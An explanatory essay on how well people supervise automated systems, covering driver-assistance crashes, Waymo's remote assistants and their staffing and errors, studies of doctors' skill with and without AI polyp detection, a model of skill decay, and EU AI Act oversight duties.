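The NTSB recommended that Ford's cameras count short glances away over a longer period and recognise a phone in the driver's line of sight. It also found that drivers could switch off automatic emergency braking and still use BlueCruise, and asked Ford to prevent this in new cars. Emergency braking would probably not have prevented these two crashes, because it likely could not handle them at night and at such speeds. *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* (Skores, 2026) reports Ford's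 reply that the investigation had found no defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. That is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, which concerns how Ford designed the system to work.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US vehicle safety standards, opened its own investigation of BlueCruise in 2024. In January 2025 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a stage that can lead to a recall. The NTSB wants NHTSA to require all new cars with such systems to have driver monitoring that limits complacency. The US has no performance standard for this monitoring yet, although the European safety rating programme and an American insurers' institute already apply stricter tests.

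In *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*, Dnistran reports that, according to Ford, its customers have driven a billion hands-free miles with BlueCruise. This suggests that fatal failures are rare, but it does not give a reliable failure rate. The NTSB found that manufacturers learn of some crashes late and report them inconsistently, and that no federal rule requires cars to record what their partial automation was doing. The figure also covers only motorways, so comparing it with the death rate on all roads would make the system look safer than it is.

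Supervisors can also cause a crash by stepping in. A Tesla in Texas ran into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports the NTSB's finding that the driver overrode the driver-assistance system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) reports that NHTSA is also investigating. If the car would otherwise have stayed on the road, this was a wrongful intervention, and a camera that checks only where the driver is looking would not have prevented it.

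### Cameras, second operators and planted tests

Uber already had cameras facing its operators in 2018, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the others. The company kept no record of checks that found nothing, so the share of operators who used their phones is unknown.

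After the crash, Uber installed cameras that sound a chime when the operator has looked away for several seconds and send a report to a supervisor. The report may matter more than the chime. In the last three minutes before the crash, the operator looked down 23 times, but only seven of those glances lasted three seconds or more. Her final glance lasted about five seconds, so a five-second timer like Ford's would have sounded at about the moment she looked up. A supervisor who had seen her earlier behaviour could have stopped her from operating test cars before that night.

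A second operator makes it harder for the first to watch television unnoticed and can also watch the road. How many more of the car's failures the pair catches depends on what the second person does. Someone who spends most of the time on a laptop will add little, and two people who both trust the car may both wait for it to brake. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second operator back in the car and explicitly assigned that person to watch the road as well as record events. It also limited the tests to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph and changed the software. Because Uber made these changes together, a better safety record would not show which of them had worked.

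Planted tests deal with the rarity of real failures. Airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and then tells the screener whether he or she found them. This keeps screeners used to finding weapons and measures how often they catch them. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues reduced misses by giving people short bursts of searches with frequent targets and immediate feedback.

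Doing this is harder in a moving car. An examiner can't safely make the car drive at a real pedestrian, and a harmless substitute, such as a light the driver must acknowledge, tests whether the driver is awake but not whether they would brake. Uber trained its operators with motorised dummies on a closed course, and could have repeated such tests unannounced. These repeat tests would probably have given a more realistic catch rate than the written and driving tests at the end of training, though a driver on a closed course expects something to happen.

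### Who answers for the crash

Uber suspended the operator and laid her off when it closed its Tempe operation in May 2018. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The following year a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. By then Uber had sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer.

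In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares such operators to the part of a car that is built to collapse in a crash and protect the people inside. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame despite having had only limited control over what the machine did, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Three Mile Island is one of her examples.

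Much of this applies to the Tempe crash. Uber chose the software, the braking delay and the number of operators. It also had the recordings that would have shown what the operator was doing. According to Streetsblog USA, the company acknowledged underestimating how hard the operators' job was.

But Uber paid this operator to watch the road. She had at least three weeks of training that covered jaywalking pedestrians, and the company's rules made using a phone while driving grounds for dismissal. The NTSB concluded that she would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe if she had been paying attention. Laboratory studies show that people who try to stay attentive often fail, which is a good excuse for someone whose mind wanders but a much weaker one for someone who puts on a television programme.

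Her responsibility doesn't reduce Uber's, though. A company with 254 operators in Tempe could expect some to break the rules, and had already found people doing so. When it estimates how safe its cars are, it has to use the catch rate of the operators it has, just as Boeing should have allowed for the pilots who would actually fly the 737 MAX. Punishing an operator may deter others, but it doesn't justify assuming that they will all be attentive.

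The argument from paid duties is also weaker for ordinary drivers. Newsday reports that prosecutors charged the Philadelphia driver with homicide while driving under the influence, and drunk driving is an offence with or without automation. But a sober BlueCruise customer isn't paid to watch the road, hasn't had weeks of training and has no supervisor reviewing the recordings. Ford's manual told drivers to keep their eyes on the road at all times, but it didn't tell them that above 65 mph the cruise control would not slow down for a stationary car.

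## Waymo's remote assistants, who advise and do not drive

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has nobody in the driver's seat of its taxis, and nobody elsewhere watches each car the way Uber's operator was supposed to. When the software's confidence is low, it can send a question to a person in a remote centre. It is therefore less of a problem if a supervisor's attention drifts during long stretches of good driving. Supervision instead depends on whether the software sends a question when it should, whether someone is free to answer, and whether the answer is right.

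### What happens in a request

Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, described how the cars request assistance in a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey. The car's software sends a request when the car encounters an ambiguous situation in which more context might help. It may do so even if it could confidently continue without help. Waymo's system then finds an available assistant who has passed a test for that type of request.

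The assistant sees the car's camera feeds and sensor data, according to the newsletter Changing Lanes. Some requests only require checking that the car is empty or clean. For others, the assistant answers a question about the scene or suggests a path around an obstacle. The answer arrives within seconds on average, and the assistant returns to a pool to await another car's request. Meanwhile, the software remains in control, and Waymo says the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone answers.

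The software also checks the advice before acting on it. In one of Waymo's example videos, the car waits to take a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it. If the connection fails, the car should find a place to pull over by itself.

Because the car can reject a remote assistant's advice, it may reject advice that is good. A passenger in Atlanta filmed his taxi stuck sideways across a road while a Waymo representative told him that it was "not taking my suggestion". The only evidence is the passenger's own posts, as Attack of the Fanboy's *Waymo car gets stuck while trying to leave a parking lot* acknowledges, but any design that lets the car reject advice has to balance this error against following bad advice.

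Assistants can correct a mistake only if the software detects that it may be wrong and requests help. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June 2026 because their software had failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones. When the software doesn't recognise a closure, nothing prompts it to send a request. The assistants' catch rate therefore cannot exceed the share of errors that prompt a request, however good their answers are.

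### Remote driving and the power to stop

In remote driving, a person steers, brakes and accelerates over a video link. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office on an inquiry into seven companies, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 30 mph travels about 13 feet in that time. Tesla lets its remote operators drive its robotaxis, but only from a standstill and at no more than 10 mph.

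Messages between Waymo's cars and its remote assistants typically take 150 milliseconds each way for American centres and 250 for those abroad. The extra tenth of a second makes little difference when a person takes several seconds to answer a question, as long as the car deals with immediate dangers itself.

One Waymo tool comes close to remote driving. The Event Response Team, a group of senior assistants in the United States who handle collisions and contact with the police, can move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, they had used the tool only in training. In every other case the software decides how the car moves, and the assistants only advise it. TCAS also has final authority over a manoeuvre, but it issues instructions that pilots must carry out.

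Assistants wait for requests, so they do not watch for cars about to make a mistake, and they mostly become involved once a car has stopped. After a Waymo car braked but still hit a student in Santa Monica, an assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. People at the scene can also take over. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer who climbed into a car, switched off the automated driving with Waymo's help, and drove it into a garage. The episode took less than three minutes.

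Waymo can stop its entire fleet or keep it off certain roads. In May 2026 it paused freeway rides because of problems at construction sites, and paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets. Regulators can also impose restrictions against the company's wishes. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after three entered a closed construction zone and another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that Waymo then suspended freeway service in its other markets. Later that month, Waymo issued another recall covering closed freeway lanes.

 

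Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that this recall also concerned junctions where police direct traffic by hand. The ban followed an earlier restriction and corrections that Waymo made after similar incidents in May. The regulator has far more authority over the fleet than any assistant, but it uses that authority only after errors become known.

### Seventy assistants for three thousand cars

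The public knew little about the staffing until Markey wrote to the companies on 3 February 2026. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo's chief safety officer revealed at a Senate hearing the next day that some assistants work in the Philippines. Two weeks later Waymo gave figures in its letter and in *Advice, not control* (2026). About 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Half work in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half work in two Philippine cities.

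Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that the fleet had grown to more than 4,000 cars by September. That month, Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* still cited the February figure for assistants, so the current ratio of assistants to cars is unclear. Waymo says better software has reduced requests per mile, which would let the staff grow more slowly than the fleet.

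Markey, a Democrat, and Buddy Carter, a Republican representative, both object to the overseas staff. Markey argues in his report that distance adds delay and security risks, and that people who influence cars on American roads should hold an American driving licence. Waymo replies that these assistants hold Philippine licences, learn the local road rules and never drive the cars. The argument about delay is weak when the assistants only give advice, but the licence argument is stronger because an assistant may have to interpret a traffic rule.

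The report's most important finding is that none of the seven companies would disclose how often their assistants intervene. Without that number, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether 70 assistants are enough. Senator Edward J. Markey's office says he has asked NHTSA to investigate and is working on legislation.

### When requests arrive together

Suppose each car sends one request every two hours and each request takes an assistant one minute (both figures are invented). Then 3,000 cars send 1,500 requests an hour, which keep 25 assistants busy on average. If the requests are independent, the number of busy assistants has a standard deviation of about 5, so all 70 would almost never be busy at once by chance alone.

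If requests tripled, Waymo would need 75 assistants. The 70 on duty could answer 4,200 requests an hour, but 4,500 would arrive, so after an hour 300 cars would be waiting and a new request would take more than four minutes to reach an assistant. If the requests were also harder and took two minutes each instead of one, Waymo would need 150 assistants. If 1,000 cars each sent a one-minute request at the same moment, the last would wait about 14 minutes.

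One person can therefore supervise many cars only if they need help at different times. A storm or a power cut can make them all need help at once.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights at major junctions. It affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But the software sometimes sends an assistant a request for confirmation first, and Waymo acknowledges in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that a spike in these requests created a backlog, which delayed answers and added to the congestion.

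According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the power cut also disrupted mobile networks. The backlog may therefore not explain every stalled car. Some robotaxis blocked others. A commentary published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car separately.

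At least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, according to the account of a later city hearing from the SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority. The cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. The surge in requests had also slowed Waymo's responses on its hotline for emergency crews, so crews who needed a car moved had to wait.

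Waymo eventually ordered its whole fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than faulty software in the cars. These causes are hard to separate because the software determines how many questions the staff receive. Hundreds of cars stopping to ask for help can block traffic across a city, even though it is reasonable for a single car to do so at a dark junction.

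Waymo's remedy was a software update that gives the cars more information about regional power cuts, Smart Cities Dive reports. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and reduces the number of available cars if necessary. This limits the assistants' load even when nobody foresaw the cause, if the company acts before the cars get stuck.

### A wrong answer in Austin

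Assistants can also give the wrong answer. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one case. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then drove past the bus.

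The Waymo car sent the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car had passed, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered no. The Waymo car drove on past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. Nobody was hurt.

The car had already acted correctly, and the assistant's answer caused it to fail. In the formula for supervised systems, this adds to *w*, the wrongful intervention rate, although here the car had requested the intervention.

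Markey's report argues that the case casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. The case also shows that advice is hard to reject when the software cannot check it. The software can check a suggested path against its sensors and wait if a cyclist is in the way. But it requests help with whether a bus's signals are active because it cannot determine this itself, so it has little basis for rejecting the answer. A safer rule might be for the car to stay put unless the software and the assistant both identify the signals as off, though this would cause some needless waiting.

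The NTSB has not yet explained the assistant's mistake. Of the two possible causes raised in the report, the lack of an American licence seems unlikely because the assistant was in Michigan, and a slow connection seems unlikely because the stop arms were still out when the car moved off.

The assistants were not the only problem. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Texas officials had already counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. Waymo blamed a software fault and updated the cars in November. Texas authorities could give feedback, but Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused their request to suspend service in school districts and said its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers.

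### What the crash rates measure

The best independent comparison with human drivers comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. They had 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries.

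Companies must report even slight contact to the federal government, whereas ordinary drivers often report nothing. The researchers therefore read the reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to Carrier Management (2026), this left 64 Waymo crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Deciding which crashes to count takes judgement, but Waymo's count would have to more than triple for its rate to match that of human drivers.

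The results vary by city. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports reductions of 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher, though the sample was small.

Waymo's own figures, which cover 271 million miles in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026, are more recent and more favourable. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 percent fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The second figure corresponds to 55 fewer crashes, which implies that about three occurred, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. Even eight would have been an 86 percent reduction, so the small number does not undermine the main result. But Waymo does not yet have enough miles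 to compare fatal crashes separately.

Waymo also chooses how to calculate the human rate. It raises the number of human injury crashes to account for unreported ones, using a 32 percent correction according to Clubic. Without that correction, the reduction would still be roughly three quarters. The comparison covers only surface streets, so it excludes the freeways from which California has barred the cars. *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (Infobae, 2026) quotes critics who object that the human average includes old cars without automatic emergency braking. This objection matters more for judging Waymo's software than for a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and existing traffic.

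Crash rates also leave out failures that do not end in a crash, such as the ambulance's 40-minute wait in San Francisco and the school bus incident in Austin.

All these figures describe the cars and their assistants together. "Driverless" means that nobody in the car is driving, and the miles include those on which an assistant answered a question. The crash rate therefore reflects both the crashes that good advice prevented and those that bad advice caused. The comparison cannot show how safely the software would drive alone, or whether the assistants make the cars safer.

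Separating the two would require knowing the number of requests, the share of answers that changed what the car did, and the share of those answers that were wrong. Markey asked for the first two, and for any crashes or near misses in which remote assistance played a part. Waymo withheld all of this as confidential and argued that the raw number of requests is not material to the software's performance because the car resolves most of them itself.

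The combined crash rate of the cars and their assistants is what matters to a passenger today. It is a less certain guide to the safety of a larger fleet, because it was measured with a particular ratio of assistants to cars and a particular rate of requests. If Waymo adds cars faster than it reduces their need for help, assistants will have less time for each request, and the past rate will no longer describe the system in use.

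## Colonoscopy with AI assistance and the doctor's skill without it

At some clinics, the same doctors perform colonoscopies with an AI aid on some days and without it on others, so researchers can measure the doctors' performance separately from the machine's. Waymo's crash rates don't allow this separation. Researchers can also check whether doctors who get used to the aid become worse at finding growths without it, as Bainbridge's argument about unused skills implies. A Polish study found such a decline, but studies in Norway and Japan did not.

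### How the aid works and what it adds

During a colonoscopy, a doctor pushes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while inspecting the bowel wall. The doctor is looking for polyps, especially adenomas, which can develop into cancer. Doctors usually remove adenomas when they find them, but in routine practice they miss 20 to 26 percent of adenomas, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection*.

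The aid analyses the live video with a neural network trained on a large collection of labelled images. When it detects a possible polyp, it draws a box around the spot on the screen, and some systems also make a sound. The doctor decides whether the spot is a polyp and what to do about it. The aid can only mark what the camera shows, so it can't detect a polyp behind a fold that the doctor didn't inspect.

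The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But the rate doesn't show what share of the patients with adenomas the doctor identified, because nobody knows how many patients had one. A doctor who finds adenomas in 25 percent of patients may have missed hardly any or a great many. The rate can therefore show a change in skill only if the mix of patients stays much the same. To measure misses directly, researchers have to examine the same patient twice in a row.

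In trials, doctors generally do better while the AI aid is on. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* cites a combined analysis of more than 30,000 participants, in which the aid raised the adenoma detection rate from 36.7 to 44.7 percent and cut the share of missed adenomas from 35.3 to 16.1 percent. The detection rate for advanced growths, which matter most for preventing cancer, rose only from 11.5 to 12.7 percent. Partly for this reason, current clinical guidance neither recommends routine use nor advises against it.

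The benefit also depends on where doctors use the aid. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* reports a randomised trial at clinics that already found many adenomas. The aid did not raise the detection rate by a statistically significant amount, and most of the additional adenomas were tiny. By contrast, Calafiore (2026) reports in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* that doctors of every skill level found more adenomas with the aid, based on over 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals.

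Outside a trial, doctors can ignore the boxes or switch the aid off. For *When AI Meets Expertise*, Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Canadian doctors who perform colonoscopies. Those early in their careers often responded to every alert, and those in mid-career mostly used the aid as a safety net. Most of the oldest group had stopped using it because the false alarms distracted them. Some studies have found 26 or 27 false alarms per colonoscopy, though most last only a moment.

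### The fall in four Polish clinics

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced the aid in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. From then on, the equipment automatically switched the aid on or off according to the date of the examination. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without the aid in the three months before its introduction with examinations done without it in the three months after. They left out each clinic's first 100 examinations after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the aid.

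| | Examinations | With at least one adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the aid's introduction | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, aid off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, aid on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The rate without the aid fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average.

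If working with the aid makes doctors worse without it, trials that compare doctors' results with and without the aid exaggerate its benefit. After the aid was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients with it on and 22.4 percent with it off, so a trial run in those months would have shown a gain of almost 3 percentage points. But the same doctors had found adenomas in 28.4 percent of patients before they had the aid.

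### Other reasons the rate might have fallen

The patients also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists. The study includes 1,382 examinations from after AI was introduced and 795 from before. The later patients examined without AI were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31 percent lower in this group. They could not adjust properly for the reason for the examination because it was unknown for more than a third of the patients.

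The detection rate with AI assistance is another reason to suspect that the later patients were different. If only the doctors' unaided skill had declined, the AI would probably have made up for much of the loss, and the trials suggest that it should have raised the rate above 28.4 percent. The rate with AI was below that level, although the difference could be due to chance. If fewer of the later patients had adenomas, the rate would drop both with and without AI.

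Workload may also have affected the result, because a doctor who withdraws the tube faster sees less of the bowel wall. The study has no data on withdrawal times. The larger number of examinations is not proof that the doctors hurried, since they were no longer doing the screening work.

The fall was very uneven. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the rate for the 14 men fell only from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, which could be due to chance. If the women had kept their earlier rate, the overall rate would have fallen by about 2 points instead of 6. The clinic with the highest initial rate also had the largest drop. Unusually high rates in one three-month period tend to be lower in the next even if nothing else changes, so some of the fall may be a return to normal.

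Even if the aid caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on such a system become less motivated and focused without it. They also argue that the passage of time alone should not explain the result, because doctors this experienced are unlikely to change much in skill over a few months. But the same argument makes a real loss of skill unlikely too. Reduced effort, or a habit of waiting for the box to appear, could develop much faster, and might also disappear faster once a doctor stopped using the aid.

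van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter in reply to the study, offer a more favourable interpretation. Doctors with an aid may spend less effort on spotting polyps and more on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding which growths matter. The letter argues that this is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the aid is absent or wrong. In their published response, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Yuichi Mori called their work hypothesis-generating and said that clinical studies should now determine whether the effect is genuine.

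### Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies performed before they had the AI aid, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Unlike counting adenomas, this does not require a laboratory result.

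| | Before | With the aid | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The aid helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first phase and the last in either group, and so no clear evidence that the doctors had lost skill or learned from the aid. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7 percent lower in the last phase than in the first, with a confidence interval from 24 percent lower to 12 percent higher. This is consistent with a moderate decline, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate of 31 percent, as far as the two measures can be compared.

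Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using the aid on other days when their unaided work declined, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so the effect may be temporary. Alternatively, the Norwegians, who were experienced and got no measurable benefit from the aid, may have paid it too little attention to become dependent on it.

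The Japanese study makes the first explanation less convincing. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura and colleagues analysed 4,712 examinations at a hospital that had installed the aid in half of its examination rooms. As in Poland, examinations with and without the aid took place during the same period, yet detection without the aid did not decline over three years. But doctors tend to improve over that time, as Pedersen and colleagues point out, and this could have hidden a loss.

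Together, the three studies don't establish that the aid makes doctors worse. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review from October 2026, searched for direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after working with AI and found it only in the Polish study.

### What pilots forget first

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. In a 2014 simulator study that Gan and Gan cite, Stephen Casner and colleagues found that pilots who rely on automation keep their hand-flying skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires, such as working out where the aircraft is without a map display.

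A polyp detector likewise leaves the handling of the scope to the doctor and takes over part of the mental work. If doctors are like pilots, their skill at that mental work is more likely to fade than their handling of the scope. But the comparison is loose, because spotting a polyp is more like recognising a face than navigating.

Pilots also need practice to fly well by hand. In a 2016 study of 126 randomly chosen airline pilots, also cited by Gan and Gan, recent practice was a better predictor than total flying experience of how well they flew a landing approach by hand. A long career may therefore give both pilots and doctors less protection against losing their skills than one would hope.

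In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to let their pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA had no process for ensuring that pilots who use automation stay proficient in manual flight. The agency was also poorly equipped to find out how often pilots flew by hand.

### Why a better checker makes skill less valuable

An organisation might let its people's skill fade even if it takes every error seriously. Gan and Gan show this with a mathematical model in which people and an automatic checker look for errors together, and the checker sometimes stops working temporarily. The people lose a fixed share of their skill each period. Practice and training restore it, but they cost money and take effect only later. The organisation chooses the spending that minimises the sum of these costs and the expected harm from missed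 errors.

In the model, the chance of detecting an error depends on the total evidence *E*. This is the sum of what people without special training would notice, what skill adds, and what the checker adds while it works. If the organisation accepts false alarms on 5 percent of correct work, the share of errors detected is

Φ(√*E* − 1.645)

Here Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. The curve flattens as detection approaches 100 percent, so additional evidence then increases detection very little.

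The following table applies this formula to people who supply 2.71 units of evidence on their own, and then to the same people with one more unit of skill. The 2.71 units and the strengths of the two checkers come from Gan and Gan's illustration.

| Checker | Evidence from the checker | Errors detected | Detected with one more unit of skill | Additional errors caught per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
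| Not working | 0 | 50.0% | 61.1% | about 110 |
| Weak | 2.25 | 72.0% | 78.7% | about 67 |
| Strong | 16 | 99.6% | 99.7% | about 1 |

The additional skill costs the same whether the checker is weak or strong. It prevents many errors every day when the checker is weak, but it is rarely useful with a strong checker unless the checker stops working. If that seldom happens, the organisation has little reason to pay for the additional skill.

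Gan and Gan then calculate what an organisation would do with each checker over a long period in which the checker keeps working, and how well its people would detect errors once the checker stopped. The figures below come from their model, with parameters they chose, not from measurements of any real workplace.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Detection while the checker works | When it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
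|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

With the strong checker, the organisation stops practising altogether. When the checker first fails, the organisation's people detect barely a fifth of the errors, not much more than the 12.6 percent that people without special training would detect. They regain most of their lost skill within ten periods because the organisation starts retraining at once.

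The strong checker is still better on average. Over a long run that includes the failures, the organisation misses 8.8 percent of errors with the strong checker and 15.0 percent with the weak one. As in the earlier example of the improved machine, the people catch a smaller share of errors, but the better automation more than makes up for it.

The model assumes that the evidence from people and the evidence from the checker can be added together. A doctor and a polyp detector look at the same video, though, and may well miss the same flat, pale growths. Gan and Gan accept that their model doesn't suit checks that share errors. A good checker can also make skill more valuable if it takes an expert to interpret its results.

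The model also doesn't explain the Polish result well. After the aid was introduced, the doctors still did almost half of the examinations in the study without it, so they had plenty of practice. The model describes a slow loss of skill through disuse, but a drop within three months looks more like a change in attention or in the patients.

### A minimum standard for when the checker fails

If an average of 8.8 percent missed errors hides an unacceptable risk during failures, the organisation can set a detection floor, a minimum share of errors that its people must be able to detect whenever the checker stops working. Gan and Gan calculate that a floor of 50 percent adds nothing to the organisation's total cost of upkeep and errors with the weak and intermediate checkers, since the organisation would keep that much skill anyway. With the strong checker, it adds about 15 percent. Even then,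 the total is about a third lower than with the intermediate checker, so in this illustration the organisation can use the strong checker and still keep its people in practice.

Another advantage of a floor is that nobody has to estimate how often the checker will fail, which is difficult if it has hardly ever failed. An organisation that minimises its expected costs needs that estimate, and it may also keep too little skill because other people suffer part of the harm. In the model, an organisation with the intermediate checker that bears only 30 percent of the harm detects 23 percent of errors when the checker first fails, instead of 50 percent.

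Promising to retrain people after a failure does not meet the floor, because training takes time. Suppose people lose 10 percent of their skill in each period, and new training first helps in the fourth period after the failure. The skill they have at the start must then last for four rounds of decisions, and by the last round it has shrunk to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent. To have one unit left by then, the organisation must start with about 1.37 units. It needs less if trainees are already close to finishing or if it can bring in outside experts sooner.

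The organisation can also accept more false alarms while the failure lasts. If it tolerates them on 20 percent of correct work instead of 5 percent, the people who had relied on the strong checker detect 50.6 percent of errors at the first failure instead of 21.5 percent, without any more skill. In the formula for supervised systems, this raises both the catch rate and the number of wrongful interventions. A doctor without the aid could do the same by removing or sampling every doubtful spot. That means more laboratory work and some extra risk of bleeding, and it doesn't help with polyps that the doctor never notices.

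A clinic whose aid breaks down can also postpone examinations that aren't urgent. An aid that appears to work but regularly misses one kind of growth is harder to deal with, because nobody knows that the doctor's own eyes are the only check for that growth. Gan and Gan recommend testing the aid alone on new cases from current work, as well as testing the people without it.

### What European law asks of the overseer

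Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions too readily. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how these people keep their competence when AI does the routine work, or how to check that they could do the work without it.

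These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The later date probably applies to polyp detectors because they are medical devices.

A defender of the Act could say that it has to cover many kinds of work, and that no single practice rule would suit both a radiologist and a bank clerk. The competence requirement also continues after the first day, so an organisation whose overseers had lost their skill would arguably be in breach. But neither the organisation nor a regulator would know about the loss unless somebody tested the overseers without the AI. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make a similar complaint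 about governance frameworks in general, which list what overseers must be able to do but contain little about whether they realistically can.

Gan and Gan propose rules like those for reactor operators, except that the minimum amount of unaided work would depend on the share of errors people must be able to detect, instead of being a fixed number of hours. For colonoscopy, van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it.

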